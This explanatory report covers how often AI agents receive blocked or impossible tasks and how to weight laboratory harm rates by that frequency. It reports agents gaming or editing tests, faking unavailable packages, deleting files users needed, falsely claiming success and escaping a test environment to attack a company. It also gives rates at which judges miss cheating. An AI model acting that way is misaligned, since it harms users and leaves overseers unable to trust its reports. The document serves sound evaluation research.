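# How often AI agents meet blocked and impossible tasks, and how to weight laboratory harm rates by that frequency

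## Blocked, broken, impossible and underspecified tasks, and why their frequency matters

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company database, which it uses to carry out tasks with little supervision. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this process as a loop in which the agent takes in its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the result, and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal or exhausts its budget. If a task has no permitted solution, the agent should instead come to a safe stop, in which it reports that it cannot finish, or asks a person, and does nothing further.

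Laboratory tests show that agents often carry on with blocked or impossible tasks instead of stopping, and that they cheat, break rules or report false success far more often on such tasks than on ordinary ones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's investigation found the worst conduct where an agent had a possibly impossible task and a lot of time to spend on it. Ordinary users also give agents impossible tasks. The danger this creates depends on how often they do so, which a laboratory harm rate does not measure.

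### What counts as harm

A harm rate is the share of tasks on which an agent does a specified harmful or rule-breaking thing. Four kinds of behaviour count here. An agent games a test when it makes a check pass without doing the work the check is meant to verify. It acts outside its permission when it uses an account, credential or system without authorisation. It destroys data when it deletes or overwrites something the user wanted to keep. For example, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose coding assistant met failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file". An agent claims false success when it reports an unfinished task as finished.

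One act can fall under several of these categories. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied agents that set up software projects so that the projects' tests will run. When the agents could not get a required package, they usually wrote a fake one. The tests then passed, and the surrounding software mostly recorded a success.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots mostly cause harm through people who act on their output, whereas agents can cause harm directly.

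Failure alone is not harm in this sense, because an agent that runs out of time or admits that it could not finish has broken no rule. But many failures do count as harm because the agent falsely claims success. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer, reports that the agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed to have completed 64 of those 71. The harm rate therefore depends heavily on the definition of harm, since counting every mistaken claim of success gives a much higher rate than counting only the claims that the agent had reason to know were false.

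### Four kinds of defective task

Researchers use different terms for tasks that have a problem before the agent starts. One paper may call a task infeasible where others would call it blocked or impossible. The kinds of task are still worth distinguishing, because they probably occur at different rates in real work and call for different responses.

A task is *impossible* if no permitted sequence of actions can complete it as specified. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command-line agent asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed, which no password or extra time would make possible.

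A *blocked* task could be completed by permitted means if a file, credential, tool, permission or service were not missing. For example, one of Matter's test projects needs a package from a private server, and the agent has no credentials for it. The job would be routine if the agent had them.

An *underspecified* task omits something the agent needs in order to know what would count as done. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Use the latest dataset", where the user has not said which dataset or where it is. The paper separates this from ambiguity, where a request has several readings and each leads to a complete answer. Instructions can also have gaps without being defective. Pu and colleagues deleted important details from office tasks set in a simulated software company to make 233 altered versions. In 15 of these, the agents reliably inferred what was missing, and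 another 18 had become different, valid tasks. Most real instructions leave something out, and Staufer and colleagues made the ability to handle underspecified instructions a condition for listing a product as an agent. Any count of underspecified tasks in real use will therefore depend heavily on which gaps the person counting decides to include.

A *broken* task contains an error in its instructions, tests or environment that stops the work or makes a checker mark correct work wrong. For example, the specification may require a function to return 4 for a certain input while the test expects 5, so a correct function fails the test. ImpossibleBench consists of tasks with contradictions like this one. A task can be both broken and impossible, because "broken" describes the cause of the problem and "impossible" describes the result. This example is impossible if the user wants the function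 to follow the specification as written and pass every test. If the user only wants a correct function, the agent can still deliver one and report the bad test.

When the kinds are hard to tell apart, it helps to ask what would repair the task. Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, sorts requests this way and shows that small changes can move a request from one group to another. In the starting example, the agent is asked for second-quarter net revenue and can find it in a table of quarterly revenue. If the question omits the word "net", the request is underspecified because the table also lists gross revenue, and one answer from the user repairs it. If the agent is instead asked to update the net revenue figure in the spreadsheet but lacks editing access, the request is blocked, and granting access repairs it. Neither repair works if the agent is asked for fourth-quarter revenue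 when the table stops at the third quarter, must use only the table, and cannot ask follow-up questions. Unlu has no category for broken tasks, which are repaired by correcting the task itself.

The last of those requests is impossible only under its own rules. The agent might find the figure if it were allowed to use other sources. Whether a task is impossible always depends on what the agent is allowed to do, which is one reason impossible tasks are hard to count.

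### Impossible for whom

An agent may fail to complete a task because nobody could have done it by permitted means, because the model was not good enough, or because the agent wrongly judged the task hopeless. Chen and colleagues distinguish these cases with three quantities. Feasibility, *f*, is 1 if the task's requirements and environment allow a proper completion and 0 if they do not, regardless of the agent's skill. Success, *c*, is also 1 or 0, but it depends on the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, control flow and stopping rules. Belief, *b*, is the probability the agent assigns to the task being feasible once the decisive evidence is available.

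Actual impossibility is *f* = 0. Model-relative impossibility is *f* = 1 with *c* = 0, however often the model tries. Perceived impossibility is a value of *b* near 0, and it is a mistake whenever *f* = 1. The opposite mistake is a high *b* when *f* = 0, which leads the agent to attempt a task it cannot properly finish.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a task is truly impossible or only beyond current models. The test set in the Hugging Face incident, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that each ask for a working attack on a software flaw, and its makers had suspected that some were impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks. That fits the suspicion but does not prove it, since a stronger model may yet solve them. The distinction may have made little difference to what the agents did. Of the tasks they discussed on an improvised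 message board, 93% came from the unsolved set, and Forlini reports that the agents had concluded that some tasks might be impossible, which appears to have pushed them towards cheating. If so, believing that a task is impossible can be enough to make an agent cheat, even if the task can be solved.

Agents can also mistake a feasible task for a blocked one and give up. Matter removed a component from each of three real software projects. All three looked blocked, but the agent found the missing parts in public sources and restored them legitimately. An agent that stopped at the first error would have abandoned a feasible task. Chen and colleagues measured how often agents gave up needlessly on 45 feasible command-line tasks. A harness tuned only to reward warranted stopping gave up on 4.4% of them, about two tasks in each run, while one tuned to reward both stopping and finishing gave up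 on 0.7%. These rates are small, but they show why an agent's declaration that a task is impossible is weak evidence that it was, and why logs of such declarations give *b* rather than the *f* that a frequency estimate needs.

A request can also change category while its wording stays the same. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) set out to make solvable tasks unsolvable by removing tools that every successful attempt had used, such as the payment service in a payment task. Human checkers examined 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed 268 as infeasible; in the other 15, a remaining tool could do the job. Cheng and colleagues warn that an agent free to look for its own tools may find many more such substitutes.

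Better models can complete some tasks that were impossible only because earlier models weren't capable enough. They still cannot recover records that never existed, but they may find more ways around a missing credential, some of them not permitted. A frequency measured with one model and one set of permissions therefore goes out of date when either changes.

A task's category may not be visible at the start. Some of the tasks that Chen and colleagues built are traps, in which the input looks usable and the obstacle appears only after the agent has begun to read files or query a system. Starting such a task is reasonable, and any misjudgement comes later. Anyone who sorts tasks by the user's opening request alone will classify these as ordinary.

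### Why the frequency matters

Suppose an agent misbehaves on half of all impossible tasks and never on any others. If 5% of the tasks it receives in real use are impossible, it misbehaves on 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 of all its tasks, or one in 40. If 0.01% are impossible, it misbehaves on 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 of them, or one in 20,000. Over a million tasks, the same agent with the same laboratory score would cause 25,000 incidents in the first case and 50 in the second.

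A class's deployment share is the fraction of real tasks that belong to it, and its class harm rate is the rate of misconduct within it. The full formula multiplies the two for each class, including ordinary tasks, and adds up the results.

Ordinary tasks can easily account for most of an agent's false claims of completion. In the *CURA* suite, 27 of the 361 tasks are labelled infeasible. The agent correctly refused 20 of these and falsely claimed to have completed the other seven, a rate of 26%. The rate on feasible tasks was lower, around 17%, but there were twelve times as many of them, so they produced at least 57 of the 64 false claims.

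It is tempting to read a deployment share off the test suite that supplied the harm rate. The suites themselves show why that fails.

| Suite | Defective tasks | Share of suite |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench (Zhong and colleagues) | all | 100% |
| Revenue table and similar requests (Unlu) | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Command-line tasks used for tuning (Chen and colleagues) | 64 of 107 | 60% |
| Retail tasks used for tuning (Chen and colleagues) | 64 of 128 | 50% |
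| Computer-use tasks (*CURA*) | 27 of 361 | 7% |

Researchers set these shares when they built their tests, rather than measuring them by observing users. Unlu wrote eight requests for each of four categories, and three of the categories were defective, which gives the 75%. Pu and colleagues say explicitly that, for one part of their suite, they generated 666 altered tasks and cut them to 100 to get the mix they wanted: 50 in which the missing detail was fatal, 30 in which results varied and 20 in which the omission did no harm.

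Suites like this make it practical to measure the harm rate on blocked tasks. If one task in 10,000 is blocked in real use, a researcher sampling at random would have to run about 640,000 tasks to find 64 blocked ones. Deliberately including many blocked tasks avoids this, but the suite then can't show how common they are in real use.

Suites with no defective tasks are no closer to real use. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents invent things, notes that most benchmark makers curate their tasks so that every one is feasible, and Cheng and colleagues make the same complaint. Shares of zero and 100% are both design decisions. The 7% in the computer-use suite looks more natural, but it also reflects what the suite's builders chose to include.

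Unlu's results show how large the resulting error can be. Under plain instructions, the model went ahead with 10 of the 24 defective requests when it should have asked or declined, and it never wrongly asked or declined on the eight sound ones. The model's error rate across all 32 requests was therefore 31%. If only 5% of requests were defective and nothing else changed, the rate would be about 2%. The test is small, and going ahead wrongly is less serious than most of the harms above, but the same calculation applies to them.

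The rate within the defective group, 10 in 24, is less affected by that change of setting than the overall figure is, so it is the number to carry over. It still depends partly on the designer's choices. Of Unlu's 24 requests, a third are underspecified, a third are blocked, and a third can't be fixed by either repair. If the model does worse on one of these groups than on the others, a different mix drawn from the same 24 requests would give a different rate for the same model.

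## The formula that turns class harm rates into an expected rate

An agent's expected harm rate in real use is the sum of deployment share times class harm rate over all classes. The formula follows from the law of total probability, the rule for calculating an event's overall probability from its probability in separate cases.

Pick one task at random from all those that users give an agent. If every task belongs to exactly one class, then harm on this task is either harm on a task of class 1, or harm on a task of class 2, and so on. No two of these can be true at once, so their probabilities add up to the overall probability of harm. The probability of harm on a task of a given class is the chance of picking such a task, multiplied by the chance of harm once it has been picked. This gives

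*R* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

where *R* is the expected harm rate, each *w* is the deployment share of a class, and each *h* is the harm rate within that class. The shares must add up to 1. Before estimating any of these numbers, the analyst also has to fix which harm counts, which agent is under study (the model, its harness and its permissions), whose tasks they are and over what period, and whether the unit is a task, a session or something else.

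The formula is exact, so any error comes from the numbers that go into it. A rate measured in a laboratory may differ from the rate in deployment, and a judge may mislabel some transcripts. *R* also counts every harm equally, however serious.

### Two models that change places

The numbers in this example are fictitious. Model A misbehaves on 50% of blocked tasks and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Model B misbehaves on 10% of blocked tasks and 0.5% of ordinary ones. There are no other classes, so if *w* is the share of tasks that are blocked, the two expected harm rates are

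*R*(A) = 0.5*w* + 0.001(1 − *w*)

*R*(B) = 0.1*w* + 0.005(1 − *w*)

If 0.2% of tasks are blocked, A's rate is 0.001 + 0.000998, or 0.20%, and B's is 0.0002 + 0.00499, or 0.52%, so A is safer. If 5% are blocked, A's rate is 0.025 + 0.00095, or 2.6%, and B's is 0.005 + 0.00475, or 0.98%, so B is safer. The two rates are equal at the break-even share, where 0.4*w* = 0.004(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 0.004/0.404, or just under 1%.

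| Blocked share | Model A's expected harm rate | Part of A's harm from blocked tasks | Model B's expected harm rate | Part of B's harm from blocked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.20% | 50% | 0.52% | 4% |
| 0.99% | 0.59% | 83% | 0.59% | 17% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 96% | 0.98% | 51% |

If half the tasks in a test suite were blocked, A would have a harm rate of 25% and B a rate of 5%. B would look almost five times safer, although A is the better choice for any user who finds less than about 1% of tasks blocked.

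The table also indicates where a developer should look for improvements. When 5% of tasks are blocked, halving A's misconduct on blocked tasks cuts its expected rate from 2.6% to 1.3%. When 0.2% are blocked, eliminating B's misconduct on blocked tasks cuts its expected rate only from 0.52% to 0.50%.

A rare class can still cause most of the harm. Blocked tasks do so when the relative risk (the harm rate on blocked tasks divided by the rate on ordinary ones) is greater than the number of ordinary tasks per blocked task. A's relative risk is 500, so blocked tasks cause most of its harm once they make up more than about one in 500 tasks. B's relative risk is 20, so its threshold is about one in 21.

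### Where the method comes from

Statisticians have used this kind of sum to compare death rates since the nineteenth century. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to the actuary Neison, who presented it to the Statistical Society of London in January 1844. The social reformer Edwin Chadwick had proposed comparing districts by their residents' average age at death. Neison objected that the districts differed in their mix of young and old people, and recalculated the figures as if each had London's age distribution. In this method, now called direct standardisation, the analyst multiplies the death rate in each age group by that group's share of a chosen standard population and adds the results. For agents, task classes replace age groups, and the tasks of real users replace the standard population.

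The expected rate depends on the choice of classes. In 1882, the statistician Westergaard compared the deaths of 341 Danish doctors with the number expected if they had died at the general population's rates. National rates by age predicted 301 deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. Separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside predicted 392, which made doctors look fairly healthy. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result. This applies to agents too, because the harm rate of a mixed class, such as Unlu's defective requests, changes with the mix.

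Software engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) defined it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". His later article for practitioners, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (StickyMinds), gives the example of a call-forwarding service where fax calls received 85 of the 500 test cases, or 17%, matching their share of the profile. When tests follow the profile, the overall failure rate on the tests is already the weighted sum. Blocked tasks may be too rare for this approach, so an analyst measures each class separately and then applies the weights.

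The weights matter because many faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

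Musa thought that usage rates were usually easy to get, for example from an earlier release or a product's business case, and that even a profile with errors was far better than none. That is reasonable for dividing up testing effort. Choosing between models A and B requires more accurate rates, because a threefold error in the blocked share can reverse the choice.

The closest precedent is the testing of automated cars, which also involves rare events and deliberately difficult tests. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, write a car's accident rate as a sum over driving scenarios. Each term multiplies how often a scenario occurs on real roads (its exposure frequency) by the probability of an accident in it. Most driving is too uneventful to reveal much, so they test dangerous scenarios more often than these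 scenarios occur on the road and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If a scenario makes up one in 10,000 situations on the road but one in ten in the test, each accident in it counts as a thousandth of an accident. They warn that without such a correction, results from hand-picked dangerous scenarios may not represent how the car performs on real roads.

The correction requires the real frequencies. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) took these frequencies from recordings of ordinary drivers in Michigan, including about 14,000 highway lane changes. They then simulated traffic in which the surrounding cars mostly drove normally but occasionally made a dangerous move. After reweighting, the simulation gave the same accident rates as ordinary traffic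 with several orders of magnitude less testing.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the sum to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, which defines a model's reliability relative to an operational profile. Zhao reports that in their tests GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked four questions of the easier kind for every harder one would therefore get about 84% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 62%.

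*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) does the same for harmful requests to chatbots. It multiplies the rate at which a model fails to refuse a category of request by how common that category is in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 15% of those involving violence or extremism. Sexual content was seven to eight times as common in WildChat, so the requests it failed to refuse were estimated to be almost ten times as frequent for sexual content, at 1.15% of all queries compared with 0.12%. Each estimate is one term of the sum. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat is not a representative sample, and offer the figures as orders of magnitude.

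### Matching units and classes

Multiplying a share by a rate only makes sense if both use the same unit. Possible units include a turn (one message and the agent's response), an attempt (one run at a task), a task, and a session, which may contain several tasks. The choice matters most for blocked tasks if agents or users keep retrying them.

Suppose that 1% of tasks are blocked, that the agent makes ten attempts at each blocked task but only one at each ordinary task, and that it misbehaves at some point on half of all blocked tasks. Blocked tasks then add 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, to the expected harm rate per task, but they account for 10 of every 109 attempts, or 9.2%. An analyst who takes the share from a log of attempts and the harm rate from a test scored by task will get 0.5 × 0.092, or 4.6%, which is about nine times the correct figure.

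The opposite mistake, multiplying a per-attempt rate by a share of tasks, makes the result too low. If the ten attempts are independent, a 50% chance of misconduct over the whole task corresponds to 6.7% per attempt. Multiplying that by the 1% share of tasks gives 0.067%, less than a seventh of the correct 0.5%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much the number of attempts can matter. They sent 313 harmful requests to several chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. A Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers each.

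Zhao points out that resolving a billing dispute may take several turns, so an assessor has to define where one task begins and ends. The assessor also has to decide how to count a task if the user gives up or the system hands it over to a person. These decisions are especially important for blocked tasks, which should often end in a handover.

Some published rates leave out some runs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 2,211 runs of office-style tasks by 11 models. In 11.4% of all runs, the agent achieved the user's goal but also made an unauthorized change. These runs are 12.8% of the successful runs. The two figures are close because 89% of runs succeeded. On blocked tasks, where an agent can rarely succeed by permitted means, a rate per successful run could be many times higher than a rate per run.

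The share and the harm rate must also refer to the same class. Suppose that, based on a count of user complaints, 5% of tasks met some obstacle, but only a fifth of these were blocked in the laboratory's strict sense. If model A treats the rest like ordinary tasks, its harm rate over the whole 5% is about 10%, which contributes about 0.5% to the expected rate. Applying the laboratory rate of 50% to the whole 5% would instead give 2.5%. A broad definition is acceptable if the harm rate is measured on the same class.

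Yu and colleagues accepted a similar mismatch in a second example, about copyright. Their failure rate came from requests for copyrighted material hidden inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. No reliable figure existed for how many real jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the share of queries that are jailbreaks of any kind, about 1%. They note that this probably overstates the risk, because many jailbreaks have other aims. The estimate could also be too low, since people can ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

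Classes must not overlap either. The first section described a coding task that is both broken and impossible. An analyst who counts it in both classes counts its harm twice.

The expected harm rate *R* is an average, so it doesn't directly give the chance that a particular user will have at least one incident. If *R* is 0.2% and tasks are independent, a user who assigns 100 tasks has an 18% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). But tasks often aren't independent. One expired credential can block everything a user asks for that day, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that work by agents with memory or tools breaks the independence assumption. The expected number of incidents in those 100 tasks is still 0.2, because averages add whether or not the tasks are independent.

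### How uncertainty carries through

Suppose the true blocked share could be up to three times higher or lower than the estimate, and the true harm rate up to two times higher or lower. If both estimates were too low by the full amount, the product would be wrong by a factor of six. That is unlikely if the two errors are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and independent uncertainties in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

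√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) = √(1.207 + 0.480) ≈ 1.30

Since e^1.30 is about 3.7, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3.7 in either direction. This assumes that both ranges have the same confidence level and that errors are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The approximation is less accurate for high rates, because a harm rate of 50% can at most double.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the share of tasks that are blocked. A perfect laboratory measurement would reduce the uncertainty only from 3.7-fold to threefold, whereas knowing the share exactly would reduce it to twofold. Running more laboratory tests therefore helps less than finding out how often users assign blocked tasks.

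The factor of 3.7 applies only to the blocked term. With a blocked share of 1%, that term is 0.1% for model B, with a range of 0.03% to 0.37%. Ordinary tasks add about 0.5%, so if B's ordinary harm rate is known exactly, its total is between about 0.5% and 0.9%. Model A's total depends much more on blocked tasks and could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.9%.

The errors in the share and the rate may not be independent. If one person counts only the most hopeless tasks as blocked, the share will be low and the harm rate probably high, and the two effects partly cancel out. If the share and the rate come from different people using different definitions, the effects may not cancel out.

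A usage log can give a range for the share of tasks that belong to the class. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate of *m*/(*s* + *M*) and an upper estimate of (*m* + *s*)/(*s* + *M*) for a log of *M* tasks of which *m* belong to the class. The small number *s* sets how much weight prior beliefs receive. With *s* = 2, a log of 100 tasks with no blocked ones gives a range from 0 to 2%, which is too wide to choose between models A and B. A log of 1,000 tasks with no blocked ones gives a range from 0 to 0.2%, which favours A. These ranges reflect uncertainty about prior beliefs, and sampling error in the log adds further uncertainty.

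Tunctürk and colleagues applied the weighted sum to a system in which three language models read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals and vote. They divided chemicals into those with one hazard statement and those with several. With the share of one-statement chemicals fixed at 20%, their range for the system's failure rate was 2.6 percentage points wide. Letting the share vary between 5% and 35% widened the range to 3.8 points. Uncertainty about this share mattered less than uncertainty about the models, but the system's estimated failure rates in the two classes were only a few points apart. The share matters far more when harm rates differ 500-fold between classes, as they do for model A.

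Repeated runs can make a laboratory rate look more certain than it is. The chemical test had 267 usable runs but only nine chemicals, and runs on the same chemical tend to succeed or fail together. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs, the upper estimate of the best model's failure rate rose from 3.6% to 34%. For the same reason, ten runs on each of 50 blocked tasks provide less evidence than one run on each of 500.

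### Reporting a break-even share

When the blocked share is unknown, an analyst can still report the share at which the decision would change. For two models that are each better on one class, it is

*w** = (gap in ordinary harm rates) / (gap in ordinary harm rates + gap in blocked harm rates)

For models A and B, the break-even share is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.4), or just under 1%. The report could then state that A has the lower expected harm rate if fewer than about 1% of tasks are blocked, and B if more are. A company whose estimates for its own tasks run from 0.1% to 0.5% should prefer A, even though the estimates differ fivefold. If they run from 0.3% to 3%, it needs better data to choose. When one model is better on both classes, there is no break-even share and the choice doesn't depend on how many tasks are blocked.

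This is better than giving each model a separate range and checking whether the ranges overlap. At a blocked share of around 1%, the ranges for A and B overlap heavily, but much of that overlap comes from uncertainty about the blocked share, which is the same for both models.

A break-even share can also help a company judge a single model. If the company tolerates an expected harm rate of 1%, model A is acceptable when at most 1.8% of tasks are blocked, and model B when at most 5.3% are.

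The break-even share is uncertain because it depends on the laboratory rates. If A's true rate on blocked tasks were 25% instead of 50%, the break-even share would rise from 1% to 2.6%. If A's rate were 100%, the share would fall to 0.4%. Errors in the ordinary harm rates matter just as much. If B's true rate on ordinary tasks were 0.2% instead of 0.5%, the break-even share would fall from 1% to 0.25%.

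These low ordinary rates are also hard to measure. In 1,000 ordinary tasks, A would misbehave about once and B about five times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Importance sampling may help here too. Angell and colleagues modify a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the modified version, and reweight the results to estimate how often the original would give such answers. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

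They tested this on single answers to chat requests, but an agent's task may involve hundreds of steps. In a 2021 paper on driving, Feng and colleagues note that importance sampling loses efficiency exponentially as the number of variables grows. They overcame this by altering only a few critical moments of each simulated drive and leaving the rest natural. A test of agents might likewise alter the model's behaviour only at the steps where misconduct is possible.

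## Laboratory harm rates on impossible and blocked tasks

Published rates of misconduct on tasks that an agent cannot properly finish range from 0% to 100%. They vary partly because the models differ and partly because researchers count different outcomes, such as a passed test, a refused network request or a changed database row. Only some of these outcomes are harms, and only the rates of those can be used as the class harm rate *h* in the formula.

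### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench from two existing sets of coding tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix reported bugs in real open-source projects, and in LiveCodeBench, it must write a single function that solves a programming problem. Both use unit tests, short programs that compare the code's output with an expected value. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to alter these tests in two ways. A *one-off* alteration changes a single expected value, for example from the correct 2 to 3. A *conflicting* alteration keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input.

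The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that obeys them scores zero, so any pass is a violation, provided the alteration makes the task impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the project's known correct fix and on the unchanged code, and discarded any alteration whose tests either version passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they did not run this check on its tasks. The finished benchmark has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each with both types of alteration.

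The best-known results are for 2025 models on the one-off version of SWE-bench. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. On the conflicting version of the same tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%, so the gap between GPT-5 and o3 shrank from 37 points to five. On the one-off version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 cheated on only three of 103 tasks (2.9%).

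The agent could also do more in the SWE-bench runs, where it had a command line and could edit the test files. In the LiveCodeBench runs it had no tools and could only submit code. Replacing the strict prompt with a looser one raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 1% to 92% of tasks on the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, but only from 54% to 66% on SWE-bench. The published headline rates all come from the strict prompt.

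Each rate is per task, measured as a share of runs rather than of individual submissions. In each run, a model could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

Counting passes also misses some misconduct, such as when an agent rewrites the tests and still fails them, or fails without cheating but then claims success. Some passes may also be mistakes rather than misconduct. Opus 4.1 once justified matching a wrong test as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes clearer cases, in which four models were given an impossible sorting task and agents often acknowledged that they were taking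 a dishonest route to avoid failing.

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original task was easier. A user whose tasks would be hard even without the contradiction that makes them impossible might therefore see a lower cheating rate than the benchmark's average.

ImpossibleBench shows that the cheating rate on ordinary tasks is above zero, but it does not give the rate. Zhong and colleagues ran a judge over passing runs on the unaltered tasks. The judge flagged some of them, and most of the flagged runs that they checked by hand were real cheating.

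### Rates for newer models

The most recent large comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

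Gray Swan describes its test as measuring how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks", so it does not present the scenarios as impossible. The difference between GPT-5's 76% and Gray Swan's 0.8% therefore doesn't show that cheating on impossible tasks has fallen. In the example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check whether any particular scenario has a permitted solution.

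These rates are also a poor estimate of misconduct on ordinary tasks in real use. Gray Swan designs its benchmarks to measure hazards, and the published figure weights its 25 scenarios equally, regardless of how common each one is among users' tasks. The figure is also imprecise. Each variant of a scenario ran five times, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a much higher figure from the evaluator METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a software test. This figure includes all cheating, successful or not, whereas ImpossibleBench counts only cheating that succeeds.

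Many newer rates also depend on a judge. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a language model read each transcript and label the tested model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules prohibited. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss some cases.

Every pass on ImpossibleBench is known to be cheating, so the benchmark can show how much cheating a judge misses. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. At the SWE-bench detection rate, a measured rate of 10% on complex coding tasks could correspond to a true rate of 15–24%, before correcting for false alarms.

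### Packages that the agent cannot obtain

Matter's study of software set-up is the best source of direct evidence on blocked tasks with newer models. Its main experiment used a simple agent with two tools, a command line and a command for finishing with an explanation. The agent had to set up a project so that its tests would run and pass. In one project, the tests needed a package from a company server that the agent couldn't reach. In another, the package was on a vendor's server and the agent lacked the certificate to connect. A third project, the control, could be set up by following its documentation.

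After each run, Matter reran the tests in a fresh environment without network access. The tests of the two blocked projects could not pass legitimately, so a pass meant that the agent had faked the package or changed the tests. Without countermeasures, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each cheated in all 16 runs. With each of two existing set-up tools, Repo2Run and SetupX, Qwen3.5-Plus cheated in 15 of 16 runs. In an earlier round, Matter asked the agent to report whether the tests passed instead of making them pass, but the agent still faked the package in all 24 runs.

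Countermeasures had very different effects on the two models:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 16/16 | 16/16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16/16 | 16/16 |
| General policy against cheating, plus the reporting tool | 16/16 | 5/16 |
| The same, plus a rule against stand-in packages | 2/16 | 0/16 |
| Strict prompt naming the forbidden act, plus the reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0/16 | 0/16 |

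The agent set up the control project in every run under every condition, so the countermeasures did not make it give up on feasible work there. The countermeasures were harder to transfer to other harnesses. Adding the strongest set to Repo2Run's existing prompt left the rate at 16 out of 16. The rate fell to zero only after Matter also changed how the model called its tools and replaced the original prompt, which put more emphasis on passing tests. The class harm rate for one model on these two tasks can therefore range from 0% to 100%, depending on its instructions and harness.

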